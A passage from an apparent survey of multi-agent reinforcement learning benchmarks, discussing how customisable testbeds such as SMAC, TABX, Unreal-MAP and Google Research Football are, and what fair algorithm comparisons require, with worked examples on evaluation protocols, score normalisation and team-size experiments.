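This has not been tested, and five maps are too few to establish a pattern. A small gain from memory can also mean that a battle was too hard for either network. The simulators also differ. The enemy in SMAX searches and pursues, so remembering where an opponent was last visible may be more useful there. But SMAX's versions of the original maps keep fixed starting positions, and SMAX processes some actions simultaneously where StarCraft II would process them in random order. These features should make a fixed sequence of actions easier to replay.

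Giving the time step to the networks without memory would help to show why memory improves results. If the gain from memory disappeared, counting time steps would be the likely reason for it. If the gain remained, the agents would probably be using something they had observed earlier. History–action relevance cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a count of time steps is also part of an agent's history.

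SMACv2 offers some indirect evidence that agents can use memory for more than counting time steps. Without memory, MAPPO's win rate in the benchmark's five-unit battles dropped significantly, although the agents still learned reasonable policies. A fixed sequence of actions fails in those battles, so counting alone could not have produced the successful policies, though it could have contributed to them.

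### Applying the tests to MABIM

These experiments cover SMAC, MPE and a version of MA-MuJoCo, but not the other five testbeds in the 2023 table. An open-loop test of MABIM would have to express orders in units rather than as multiples of recent demand, because with multiples even a fixed sequence of actions would follow demand. A memory test would face a similar problem, because MABIM's observations already include the average and spread of past demand. If networks with and without memory performed equally well, it might be because the simulator had already summarised the history they needed.

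## What it means for a benchmark to be customisable

In the 2023 comparison, Yang and colleagues mark four of the eight testbeds as flexible, explaining flexibility only as user customisation. Later comparisons have a similar column, but the entry for the same simulator often differs. Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons don't specify what the user wants to change or how much work the change takes.

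### What users change, and how

Users may want to change four things:

- *Settings* are numbers and switches that the developers already provide, such as the storage space per product in MABIM or the opponent's difficulty in football.
- A *scenario* is a starting situation, such as a football drill with four attackers and two defenders.
- The *interface* consists of what agents observe, which actions they can choose and what earns them reward.
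- *Rules* determine what happens once the agents have acted.

Changing a benchmark's rules can alter a task more deeply than changing its settings. MABIM, for example, lets users replace the rule for dividing warehouse space when too much stock arrives. Suppose 50 units each of two products arrive and there is room for 50. The built-in rule accepts 25 of each, so each agent's order affects how much of the other's is accepted. If the warehouse accepted the more profitable product first, it would take all 50 units of that product and none of the other. The favoured agent could then ignore the other agent's orders, even though the numbers of products, agents and storage spaces would be the same.

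The three common ways to make a change are editing the source code, editing a configuration file, and using a graphical editor. Almost any open-source simulator is customisable for someone willing to rewrite it. Editing a configuration file takes less skill. Researchers can also publish the file with their results so that others can run the same task, whereas a change in the source code is easier to overlook.

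### Four tables, four meanings

The table below compares the marks in four publications. The last column comes from *Unreal-MAP* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for building multi-agent tasks with the Unreal game engine. A dash means that the testbed received a cross or no mark.

| Testbed | Yang and colleagues: flexibility | Hu and colleagues: customisable | *TABX*: configurable parameters | *Unreal-MAP*: free task construction |
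|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | – | ✓ | Partial | – |
| Google Research Football | – | – | – | – |
| MPE | – | ✓ | Not listed | – |
| MA-MuJoCo | – | – | Not listed | – |
| GoBigger | ✓ | ✓ | Not listed | – |
| Neural MMO | ✓ | ✓ | Not listed | – |
| MABIM | ✓ | ✓ | Not listed | Not listed |
| TABX | Not listed | Not listed | ✓ | Not listed |
| Unreal-MAP | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | ✓ |

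SMAC's four marks for customisability are a blank, a tick, a partial mark and another blank. Hu and colleagues ask whether users can vary things such as the number and types of agents, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The criterion in *TABX* is whether users can change parameters without editing the code. *TABX* cites the SMACv2 paper for its partial mark, so the mark may reflect the randomised teams and positions of that later version. Hu, Fu and colleagues apply the strictest test, pointing out that users cannot turn a StarCraft battle into a football match. Every simulator of a single subject fails that test, and MABIM presumably would too.

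Football is one of two testbeds with no mark in any column, and its blanks are the hardest to justify. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) calls it "highly customizable and flexible". *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) creates new starting situations by placing the ball and every player at random, and lists switches for the offside rule, random events and what ends an episode. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) uses purpose-built eleven-a-side scenarios for training that gets harder in stages. Football therefore offers adjustable settings and new scenarios, though users have to write the scenarios in code.

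MABIM, TABX and Unreal-MAP each receive full marks for customisability in their own developers' comparison tables, but the marks cover different things. MABIM has built-in options for observations, actions and rewards, but every task is about stock control. TABX has parameters for the units, terrain, scripted opponents and physics, but not for the reward, so changing the reward would presumably mean editing the code. A table with a separate column for each kind of change would probably give neither MABIM nor TABX full marks.

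### How TABX works

In TABX, two teams fight on a field, as in SMAC, but aiming is harder. A SMAC agent selects its target from a list, whereas a TABX agent has to turn and position itself so that the target lies inside a rectangle in front of it. Each TABX unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it and has seven actions: four directions of movement, two rotations, and an attack (or, for support units, healing).

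Users can adjust four groups of parameters:

- *Units.* There are nine types, including farmers, archers and healers, with adjustable health, speed, damage and range.
- *Terrain.* Lava causes damage, swamps slow units down, and bushes hide units from opponents outside them until the hidden units fight.
- *Scripted opponents.* There are five skill levels. At the "random" level every action is random, at "medium" one in five is, and at "expert" one in a hundred.
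- *Physics.* Users can change the length of a time step and how strongly units bounce off each other, for example.

TABX has a graphical editor that lets users place units and terrain with a mouse and save the result as a scenario. Users can also change parameters between episodes without recompiling, whereas SMAX has to recompile for each new scenario. In a test with 100 randomly generated scenarios, TABX ran consistently faster than SMAX once compilation time was included. When the scenario stayed the same, TABX could be slower, especially with large teams and few parallel copies, because its rules take more computation.

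The developers also tried to reproduce three SMAX battles in TABX by matching the units and their movement as closely as possible. IPPO and MAPPO still learned differently in the two simulators. Two of the battles were harder in TABX. In the third, five marines against six, the algorithms performed worse in TABX than in SMAX at first, but better after about 2 million steps. The tasks were not equivalent because the simulators still had different rules for seeing and attacking.

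### What varying the battles reveals

*TABX* compares IPPO and MAPPO in eight ready-made battles, with five seeds each and medium-level opponents. IPPO did better in three of them:

- In *crossfire*, agents have to use patches of lava to their advantage, and each can see most of what matters.
- In *vsrangers*, short-range units have to catch archers that keep their distance.
- In *ambush*, two cannons hide in bushes to defeat a king with 800 health.

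MAPPO's critic receives the full state during training, which helps little when an agent's own view is sufficient. The developers suggest irrelevant information may even mislead the critic. In SMACv2's random battles, by contrast, IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so those battles would not have revealed the difference between the two algorithms.

To test the explanation, the developers compared each critic's value estimates with the average return from many simulated continuations. MAPPO's estimates were clearly more accurate in *clover* and *ribbon*, where the agents start facing different ways and no single agent can see all the threats. They were little or no more accurate in *crossfire* and *vsrangers*. Larger errors were also associated with lower returns (correlation −0.82).

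The eight battles also differ in their units, enemies and terrain, so they are not a fully controlled experiment. A cleaner test would compare two versions of *clover*, one with the agents facing different ways and one with them all facing the same way. This would be easy to set up because users can rotate a unit in the editor with a key press. The developers describe their experiments as mainly illustrative and do not claim fundamentally new insights into the algorithms.

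Two other comparisons come closer to changing one thing at a time. In *pingpong* and *encirclement*, agents take damage while approaching a stationary archer and get no positive reward until they land a precise hit. The main difference is that *encirclement* lets them approach from more angles. An added reward for reaching unfamiliar states helped MAPPO in both battles, but in *encirclement*, choosing actions more randomly helped about as much.

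In the second comparison, only one attribute of the units varied during training, either health, speed or attack damage. Agents that trained with varied health won far fewer battles against unfamiliar set-ups than agents that trained with varied speed or damage. Health is not necessarily harder to learn about, because the sizes of the changes may have differed. Among TABX's default units, health ranges from 25 to 685, a factor of 27, while speed ranges from 0.5 to 1.4, a factor of less than three.

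### Building a task from scratch in Unreal-MAP

Unreal-MAP allows much larger changes. Its software has five layers. The bottom three contain the game engine, the platform's core systems in C++ and a set of basic components. In the fourth, users design agents, objects and maps with Blueprints, Unreal's graphical programming language. Most changes can be made in the top layer alone, where users choose agents and maps and define observations and rewards in Python.

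Hu, Fu and colleagues built 15 example tasks from four scenarios, including battles with 100 agents a side and a contest in which three teams try to hold a flag. In one scenario, which comes close to a controlled experiment, eight agents fight a monster with 400, 600 or 800 health and earn a reward only if they kill it. The researchers also copied a physical arena into the simulator, trained policies there and ran them on real ground vehicles and drones. The policies succeeded in 94% of 512 simulated trials and in 14 of 15 real ones.

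Unreal-MAP offers this freedom but runs more slowly than simulators built for graphics cards. With about 20 agents, it ran at roughly 1,000 steps per second, close to SMAC's 1,200, while JaxMARL ran at 200,000 to 2.7 million. Hu, Fu and colleagues stress that they do not intend the 15 tasks as benchmarks. Unreal-MAP is a tool for making environments, so somebody still has to choose the tasks and scores for a shared benchmark.

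### How football results became hard to compare

When every team alters a testbed to suit its own project, the results are no longer comparable. Google Research Football is the best-documented case. Its original paper focused on controlling one player at a time, and researchers who wanted to control several had no standard settings to follow. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists ten earlier studies, whose tasks include three attackers against one defender, a five-a-side attack on half a pitch, and full matches.

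*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, also from 2023, proposed a common standard. The table shows this standard alongside the choices available to researchers.

| Setting | Choices | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Official drills, custom drills, full matches | Six drills, plus five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches |
| Opponent's difficulty | Anything from 0 to 1 | One level per task |
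| Goalkeeper | Learned policy or built-in AI | Built-in AI |
| Actions | 19, or 20 with an option to let the built-in AI decide | 19 |
| End of a drill | A goal, a lost ball, the ball leaving the pitch, a time limit, or only some of these | Any of the four, with a limit of 400 steps |
| Reward | Goals only, goals plus progress up the pitch, or a custom reward | One of the two official rewards |
| Observation | The standard 115 numbers, or custom features | Both tested |
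| Score | Win rate or average reward | Win rate |

A small setting such as the twentieth action can matter a lot. When an agent chooses it, the game's own script controls the player, so part of the team's skill may come from the script. Song and colleagues found that this option greatly speeds up early training. *Boosting Studies* objects that an earlier system, TiKick, used it in eleven-a-side matches while its paper claimed that TiKick was the first to tackle them.

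The same drill can also produce very different results. In the drill with three attackers, Yu and colleagues reported scores of 88% for MAPPO and 8% for QMIX, while *Boosting Studies* reported 90% and 87%. *Boosting Studies* used a version of QMIX with an extra term that encourages exploration, and it reported the best average win rate during training, whereas Yu and colleagues used the last ten evaluations. The published figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm, the settings or the scoring. The gap remained in harder tasks. QMIX won 20% of corner-kick drills and no eleven-a-side matches, while MAPPO won 51% and 45%.

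*Boosting Studies* also measured the effect of some settings. Adding a reward for moving the ball forward made learning better and more stable in all six drills. In five-a-side matches, teams rewarded only for goals learned to keep the ball without attacking. Hand-built features such as the position of the nearest opponent usually helped too, but in the corner and counterattack drills the Multi-Agent Transformer did about as well without them. A study that used only the 115 numbers would therefore probably show a larger lead for the Transformer over algorithms that depend more on these features.

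The standard differs from the original game only in the corner-kick drill, which it ends when the attackers lose the ball instead of letting play continue. Win rates for "the corner drill" can therefore refer to two different tasks.

### What researchers have used since

A few later papers suggest that researchers have only partly adopted the standard. *M3HF* (2025), which trains agents with human feedback, cites the earlier benchmarking work and uses a five-a-side match with the same 3,000 steps, half-time point and 19 actions. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* uses the same group's training software but its own scenarios. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two of the six drills and describes two reward schemes.

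Other papers depart further from it. *AIR* (2024), which proposes an exploration method, uses three official drills but, to speed up training, ends an episode as soon as the ball enters the attackers' own half. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plays eleven-a-side matches at difficulties of 0.05 and 0.95, while Song and colleagues used 1.0. Papers can also give different values for the same named level. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* gives the default "medium" difficulty as 0.5, but in the original paper it is 0.6.

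Some of these departures are justified. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics* searches for situations in which trained policies fail, so a fixed starting line-up would defeat its purpose. A standard should therefore allow such changes and make them easy to see.

An online ranking avoids the problem by running all the matches itself. The one described in *Boosting Studies* accepts agents for five-a-side and eleven-a-side football, plays them against each other and lets users download replays. By 2023 it had run about 48,000 matches. The ranking compares finished agents under the same conditions, but their makers may have trained them with different rewards and amounts of computation, so its results are weaker evidence of which learning algorithm is better.

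### Named configurations alongside a free editor

Developers can offer an open editor and still provide a common reference by publishing some configurations with fixed names and version numbers. TABX partly does this. Its "challenges" fix both the units and the terrain, while its other scenarios let users combine any set of units with any terrain.

A name is not enough to identify a task, though. In the TABX scenario 2F1M2Avs2S1K_2L2B2S, two farmers, a mammoth and two archers face two assassins and a king, and there are two patches each of lava, bush and swamp. The name doesn't include the positions of the patches or the strength of the units, and both can vary. The king in *ambush*, for instance, has 800 health, while the default king has 346.

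The name should therefore point to a file that records everything that affects the result: starting positions, observations, actions, rewards, the opponent's script and difficulty, the conditions for ending an episode, the score and the software version. If any of these changes, the version number should change too, and the old file should remain available. For example, MPE2 corrected the rewards in Collect Treasure but kept the task's name, even though the correction may have changed its scores.

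Researchers who need a different set-up could also report results on the nearest named configuration and list what they changed. *AIR*, for example, could have trained with its shortened drills and tested on the standard ones. Small tasks need little extra computation. With 128 CPUs and one graphics card, *Boosting Studies* trained a policy-gradient algorithm in less than an hour on the drill with three attackers, and in three to five hours on the corner drill. An eleven-a-side run took 8 to 17 hours with four graphics cards, so repeating full matches under two sets of rules would be harder for a small group.

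Fixed configurations also create a risk that researchers will tune their algorithms to a few familiar maps. A configuration can reduce this risk by specifying a generator instead of a single map, as in SMACv2. Everyone then uses the same probabilities for teams and starting positions, but individual battles still vary.

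## What a fair comparison of algorithms requires

A named configuration lets two research groups run the same task, but their comparison can still be unfair. If one group trains for five times as long, or tries fifty settings for its own algorithm and only one for the rival's, the better score may have little to do with the algorithm. Even a carefully run test on one map is weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on any other map.

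A fair comparison meets two conditions:

- *Attribution*: the difference in scores comes from the algorithms, not from luck, tuning, computing time, software versions or scoring rules.
- *Coverage*: the difference holds over the range of tasks that the researchers make claims about.

How much coverage a comparison needs depends on the claim. Results from a single map are enough to claim that QMIX beats VDN when five marines face six, but the claim that QMIX is better for cooperative teams needs much broader coverage. The table matches each gap from earlier sections to the condition it mainly undermines.

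| Gap or flaw | Mainly damages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Coverage | IPPO beats QTRAN in MABIM with 200 products and loses with 2,000 |
| One scripted opponent | Coverage | Teams trained on SMAC's original enemy often fail against new scripts |
| No changing outside conditions | Coverage | A stocking rule does well until demand shifts |
| Tasks that agents can win without observing | Coverage | A high SMAC win rate need not show skill at acting on partial information |
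| Too few adjustable settings | Both | Researchers cannot vary one factor to test an explanation |
| Many settings and no agreed defaults | Attribution | Football teams train with different rewards and rules for ending a drill |
| Different random conditions for each algorithm | Attribution | One algorithm may get easier demand, which a shared recorded trace prevents |

Most of the gaps in the 2023 comparison are settings it did not test. A larger and more varied simulator can help fill those gaps, but it does not correct for unequal tuning or a lucky run.

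### What 75 papers left out

The best evidence on attribution, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), is a few years old. It examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether one algorithm's lead over another was due to chance. Many did not state how often the agents were tested during training, or over how many episodes. Roughly 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, which removes one part of a new method to see how much that part contributes.

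Gorsane and colleagues also collected the scores that different papers had reported for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their sample. The scores varied widely on MMM2, a SMAC map where a mixed team of ten units faces twelve. Software version and training length explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other detail they reported, which leaves unreported details or chance as explanations. If a researcher compares QMIX's score from one paper with a new algorithm's score from another, the difference may reflect this variation rather than the algorithms.

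### Six maps instead of fourteen

SMAC's software includes 23 maps, and researchers have never agreed on which to use. Most papers in the 2022 sample tested only a few. Gorsane and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter by reanalysing data that SMAC's developers had published. The data covered QMIX, VDN and two other algorithms, with five training runs each on 14 maps. QMIX performed best over all 14 maps combined, as the developers had concluded. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common mix in the literature, QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from fewer steps.

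There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so this selection shows only that such a reversal is possible, not that anybody picked maps dishonestly. A research group could produce the same reversal by accident, for example by dropping the maps on which no algorithm had learned by the deadline.

Saturation makes it harder to choose maps. By 2021, the best reported win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular maps. If every algorithm wins all its battles on a map, the results can't be used to rank them, so researchers have a good reason to leave that map out. They then depend on the few hard maps that remain. Gorsane and colleagues want the developers of each testbed to name a compulsory minimum set of tasks, with exact settings, before anyone has results that could bias the choice.

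### The 2022 protocol in numbers

Gorsane and colleagues propose default values for each stage of a comparison:

- *Training length.* Off-policy algorithms, which store and reuse old experience, train for 2 million steps. QMIX is one. On-policy algorithms such as MAPPO learn only from their current behaviour and get 20 million.
- *Training runs.* Each algorithm trains ten times on each task, with a different seed each time.
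- *Tests during training.* Every 10,000 steps, the current policy plays 32 evaluation episodes.
- *Final test.* The best joint policy found during training plays 320 new episodes.
- *Summary.* Researchers combine the results across tasks with an interquartile mean and give a 95% bootstrap interval.

The final test corrects the bias that comes from choosing a policy by its best test result. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 50% throughout a run of 2 million steps. A test of 32 episodes has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or about 9 percentage points. The run contains 200 such tests, so the best of them will show a win rate of roughly 74% by luck alone. Replaying the chosen policy for 320 new episodes removes this bias and cuts the standard error to about 3 points.

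The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 14 maps, it averages the middle 70 of 140 scores. One failed run therefore affects it less than it would an ordinary mean, and it varies less from sample to sample than a median. To get a 95% confidence interval, a program draws ten runs at random from each map's ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

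The tenfold difference in training length is the most debatable default. Gorsane and colleagues justify it because on-policy algorithms need more experience and, with modern simulators, usually take little extra time to collect it. The difference is fair if computing time is the scarce resource. If training steps are scarce, as with a real robot, it gives an on-policy algorithm such as MAPPO ten times as many of them. Neither equal steps nor equal computing time is a neutral basis for comparison, so a paper should state which it uses.

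### Scores that depend on who else is in the test

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Gorsane and colleagues rescale them before averaging. On each task, an algorithm with return G gets

normalised score = (G − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

where the lowest and highest returns are taken over all the algorithms in the comparison. The worst algorithm on a task scores 0 and the best scores 1. This has an awkward consequence, because adding another algorithm can change the order of those already there.

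In an invented example, three algorithms are compared on two tasks, with one run each. A fourth algorithm, D, is then added and does very badly on the second task.

| Algorithm | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Average score without D | Average score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| D | 10 | −30 | – | 0.00 |

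Before D is added, scores on task 2 have a range of 10, so A's deficit of 5 lowers its rescaled score by 0.5. Adding D widens the range to 50, so the same deficit lowers the score by only 0.1. A now overtakes B, although neither algorithm's results have changed. Using the interquartile mean doesn't prevent this, because the scores are rescaled before the mean is taken.

Fixed limits would solve this. Win rates already have them, at 0% and 100%. For other scores, a testbed's developers could publish two reference values for each task, such as the return of a random policy and that of a good hand-written rule. Publishing the raw returns, which Gorsane and colleagues also recommend, at least lets others redo the calculation.

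### Two papers from 2026

Recent papers still rely heavily on the familiar testbeds. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces S2Q, a value-splitting method that keeps track of the second- and third-best joint actions so it can switch quickly when its estimates change. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a reward for actions that change what teammates do several steps later, if the team benefits.

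| | S2Q | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Original SMAC maps | 6, with 5 to 27 agents | 5, with 5 to 10 agents |
| SMACv2's random battles | 3, with 5 agents | 1, with 5 agents |
| Other StarCraft tasks | 4 that require communication, with 3 to 11 agents; 3 with mixed enemy scripts, with 3 to 5 | None |
| Football | 2 drills, with 3 and 4 attackers | None |
| MPE | None | 3 tasks with 5 agents, one of them repeated with 10 |
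| Training runs per task | 5 | 5 |
| Measure of spread | Standard deviation | Standard deviation |

Two papers cannot represent a whole field, but they show what careful work can look like now. Both report the spread across runs, include ablation studies and go beyond SMAC's fixed starting positions. The range of tasks has changed less. The largest team has 27 members, the same maximum as in 2019, and no task has changing outside conditions such as customer demand. Four of the original SMAC maps, all of them hard, appear in both papers.

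Using five runs instead of the recommended ten matters less when the lead is large. On the map where six zealots hold a passage, MAGIC won 83.4% of battles and its closest rival, SCIC, won 72.6%. Their standard deviations were 4.1 points or less, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the 10.8-point lead is more than four standard errors. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, MAGIC leads by only 2.6 points, about two and a half standard errors, and ten runs would make that result much more reliable.

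The two papers differ more in how they handled tuning. Yu and colleagues used one group of settings for MAGIC's own components on every task. They gave all methods the same number of steps, although MAGIC took about 37.5% longer to train than plain MAPPO. For S2Q, the researchers tuned its new settings and let one of them vary from map to map, while the rival methods ran on their developers' code. Gorsane and colleagues ask for an equal tuning budget for every algorithm. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain S2Q's lead over QMIX (an average of 73% against 44% on the six SMAC maps), but it could matter against closer rivals.

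QMIX's scores may also vary between papers. Yu and colleagues report 78.5%, 74.2%, 58.6% and 48.2% for QMIX on the four shared maps. In the S2Q experiments, QMIX averaged 44% over six maps. If it had done equally well on the four shared maps there, it would have won only about 2% of battles on the other two, which is possible but unlikely. Both papers use the same code library, PyMARL2, so different training lengths or settings are the more likely cause of the variation.

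### Eleven algorithms without an enemy

In SMAC and football, agents always cooperate to defeat an opponent. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the leading algorithms on those benchmarks also do well without an opponent. They ran 11 algorithms on 21 tasks, with five runs each. In one group of tasks, agents search a large grid for food that they can collect only together. In others, they deliver shelves in a warehouse, cook soup, or stand on pressure plates to open doors for each other. Three tasks use images as observations.

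Several methods with strong results in SMAC or football did badly in other environments. EMC, MASER and EOI add rewards for exploring, which should help when the team is rarely rewarded. In a food search with five agents on a 20-by-20 grid, they scored between 0.01 and 0.03 out of 1, while MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO with no special exploration, scored 0.78. CDS, which encourages agents to behave differently from one another, was an exception. It had done well in SMAC and football, and it was also among the best methods in the warehouse and in MPE's Simple Spread.

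These results are good evidence about coverage but weaker evidence about the algorithms' limits. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the settings for most methods from the original papers and did little further tuning, because preliminary trials had shown no significant differences. Settings chosen for StarCraft may still limit a method's performance in a food search. Ten of the algorithms used parameter sharing, but HAPPO did not. The published margins are 75% intervals, which are little more than half as wide as 95% intervals from the same data, so one algorithm's lead over another looks clearer than it would under the 2022 protocol.

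Papadopoulos and colleagues ran Simple Spread with four, five and eight agents, which allows a direct comparison of team sizes. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | 4 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | −767 | −1,801 | −13,260 |
| CDS | −809 | −1,642 | −6,251 |
| MAPPO | −971 | −1,910 | −5,926 |
| MAA2C | −1,190 | −2,313 | −5,962 |
| QMIX | −1,278 | −2,531 | −6,414 |

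QPLEX was the best of 11 algorithms with four agents, second with five and last with eight. The ranking can therefore change greatly between four and eight agents, far fewer than the thousands in MABIM. However, QPLEX's average with eight agents has a margin of ±6,200, so some of its runs went far better than others and a typical run may not have come last.

The eight-agent column also shows how much a rescaled score can depend on which algorithms are included. QMIX's normalised score is 0.93 among all 11 algorithms, but it drops to 0.52 without QPLEX and EOI, which both averaged about −13,200. The scale therefore depends mostly on two algorithms whose results varied enormously from run to run.

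Papadopoulos and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of steps on a given task, unlike Gorsane and colleagues. On Simple Spread, a run took about 3 hours with MAPPO and about 15 with QMIX, so MAPPO could have trained for five times as many steps in the same time. In the warehouse, a run of EMC took 19 days, while one of MAA2C took 9 hours. A table of final scores doesn't show these differences, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also publish the training times.

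### Three levels of unfamiliarity in CAMAR

Testing many separate tasks is one way to widen coverage. Another is to test each trained policy on situations that it has not seen. The routing simulator *CAMAR*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, has an evaluation protocol of this kind. Its agents are discs that have to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. The protocol builds on the one by Gorsane and colleagues and keeps the interquartile mean and 95% intervals, but it adds three levels of test:

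- *Easy* uses new starting points and goals, on the same type of map and with the same number of agents as in training.
- *Medium* uses similar maps with a different number of agents and different obstacle settings.
- *Hard* uses street maps of a type absent from training, often with a different number of agents too.

The developers publish the maps and fix the random seeds, so every research group faces the same unfamiliar situations. Too few benchmarks do this. Of the 12 simulators in *CAMAR*'s comparison table, only CAMAR and the grid-based routing simulator POGEMA have a tick for evaluation protocols. That column is open to interpretation, because the longer version of *CAMAR* names SMACv2 in its text as an example of a benchmark with a protocol but gives it a cross in its table.

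*CAMAR*'s experiments cover 12 map settings with 8 or 32 agents. On maps with scattered obstacles, 83% of MAPPO's agents reached their goals, compared with 41% of IPPO's. In mazes, 57% of MAPPO's agents and 21% of IPPO's did. The two algorithms also differed in some of TABX's battles, though they performed almost identically in SMACv2. Giving the agents hints from RRT*, a conventional path planner, raised IPPO's success in mazes to 51% but barely changed MAPPO's, at 56%. Much of MAPPO's advantage in mazes may therefore come from finding routes rather than avoiding teammates.

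The levels measure how far conditions can differ from those in training before a policy fails, but not which change causes the failure. If a policy passes Easy and fails Medium, the extra agents or the denser obstacles could be responsible, and separating their effects requires a different kind of experiment.

### Changing only the size of the team

Hu and colleagues use five elements to describe an experiment that tests an algorithm under changed conditions. Researchers state the source condition, for which they designed or trained the algorithm, and the target condition, in which they test it. They change one assumption between the two, for example by moving from five agents to ten, and hold the others as steady as possible. They also state how much adaptation they allow, from none to full retraining, and how they will measure success or failure.

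None of the experiments on team size described so far fully meets this standard. Adding an agent to Simple Spread also adds a landmark, and makes the square more crowded if its default size is kept. MABIM's scaling tests also changed the product mix. Using exact copies of the same products would avoid this.

| Element | Team-size comparison in MABIM |
|---|---|
| Source condition | 200 products, one warehouse, 100 units of space per product |
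| Target conditions | 400, 1,000 and 2,000 products, made up of exact copies of the original 200 |
| Controlled shift | The number of agents; the mix of products, the space per product and each product's demand stay the same |
| Allowed adaptation | Training from scratch at each size, with an equal tuning budget for every algorithm and size |
| Measure | Profit per product as a share of the same algorithm's profit at 200, over ten runs |

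Suppose the larger task is made by copying the products, and the order is the same for every copy of a product. With ten times as many products, ten times as many goods arrive and the warehouse has ten times the space, so the same fraction fits. A policy that earns a certain profit per product with 200 products therefore earns the same with 2,000, as long as it makes no random choices and receives the warehouse totals divided by the number of products. This means the larger task offers at least as much profit per product as the smaller one. If an algorithm earns less per product after retraining on the larger task, the loss comes from the difficulty of learning with more agents.

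The comparison requires retraining for the same reason. Reusing the old policy on the copies would leave its score unchanged and reveal nothing.

If the agents share a network, 2,000 products generate ten times as much experience per simulated day as 200, although identical copies add little variety. Researchers could hold constant either the number of simulated days or the number of individual decisions. Plotting profit against both would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

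IPPO, MAPPO and QTRAN would be sensible algorithms to compare. Including MAPPO would help to show whether IPPO collapsed because it estimates value from local observations alone. Based on the training times Yang and colleagues reported, ten runs of IPPO and QTRAN at the smallest and largest sizes would take about 1,080 hours on one A100, excluding tuning.

### One broad benchmark or several narrow ones

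Of the two parts of the definition, a broad benchmark helps with coverage and a set of narrow ones helps with attribution. The copied-products experiment is strong on attribution, but its result applies only to interchangeable agents that share a warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues' 21 tasks are strong on coverage, but the food search and the soup kitchen differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from the scores alone why an algorithm did well in one and badly in the other.

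A broad set of tasks also has to be weighted. Seven of the 21 tasks are food searches, so a plain average would give a third of the weight to one kind of problem. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each benchmark first. Anyone calculating a single total for a simulator like MABIM would similarly have to decide how many of its 51 tasks should involve scale, shortage of space or shifting demand.

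Limited computing time favours a small number of well-chosen tasks. Yu and colleagues found that one run of MAGIC on one StarCraft map took 11.4 hours on an ordinary graphics card, which implies about 8.3 hours for MAPPO over the same 10 million steps. Testing MAPPO on StarCraft alone under the 2022 protocol would require ten runs of 20 million steps on each of 14 maps, or about 2,300 hours (97 days) on one card. Fast simulators such as SMAX reduce this time. A group without them has to cut either runs or tasks, and should cut whichever matters less to its claim. A few tasks with many runs can support a claim about one skill, but not a claim about cooperative learning in general.

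Procedural generation seems an easy way to get varied tasks from one simulator, but Gorsane and colleagues, who otherwise favour tests of generalisation, note that it may make research less precise. When every battle differs, an algorithm's score depends partly on which battles it was given, and a failure is harder to trace to a particular weakness. Gorsane and colleagues accept that fixed tasks may be better for researchers who are developing an algorithm in small steps.

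A testbed's developers can avoid some of the loss of precision by generating a few hundred tasks once, publishing them, and reserving some for testing. Researchers can then run every algorithm on the same easy and hard cases, as with a shared demand trace. If the developers also publish the settings used to make each task, such as the number of agents, the starting distance and the enemy's script, researchers can sort the results by one factor at a time. The effects of factors that vary together would still be hard to separate, so the generator has to vary them independently, or keep all but one fixed in some of the tasks.
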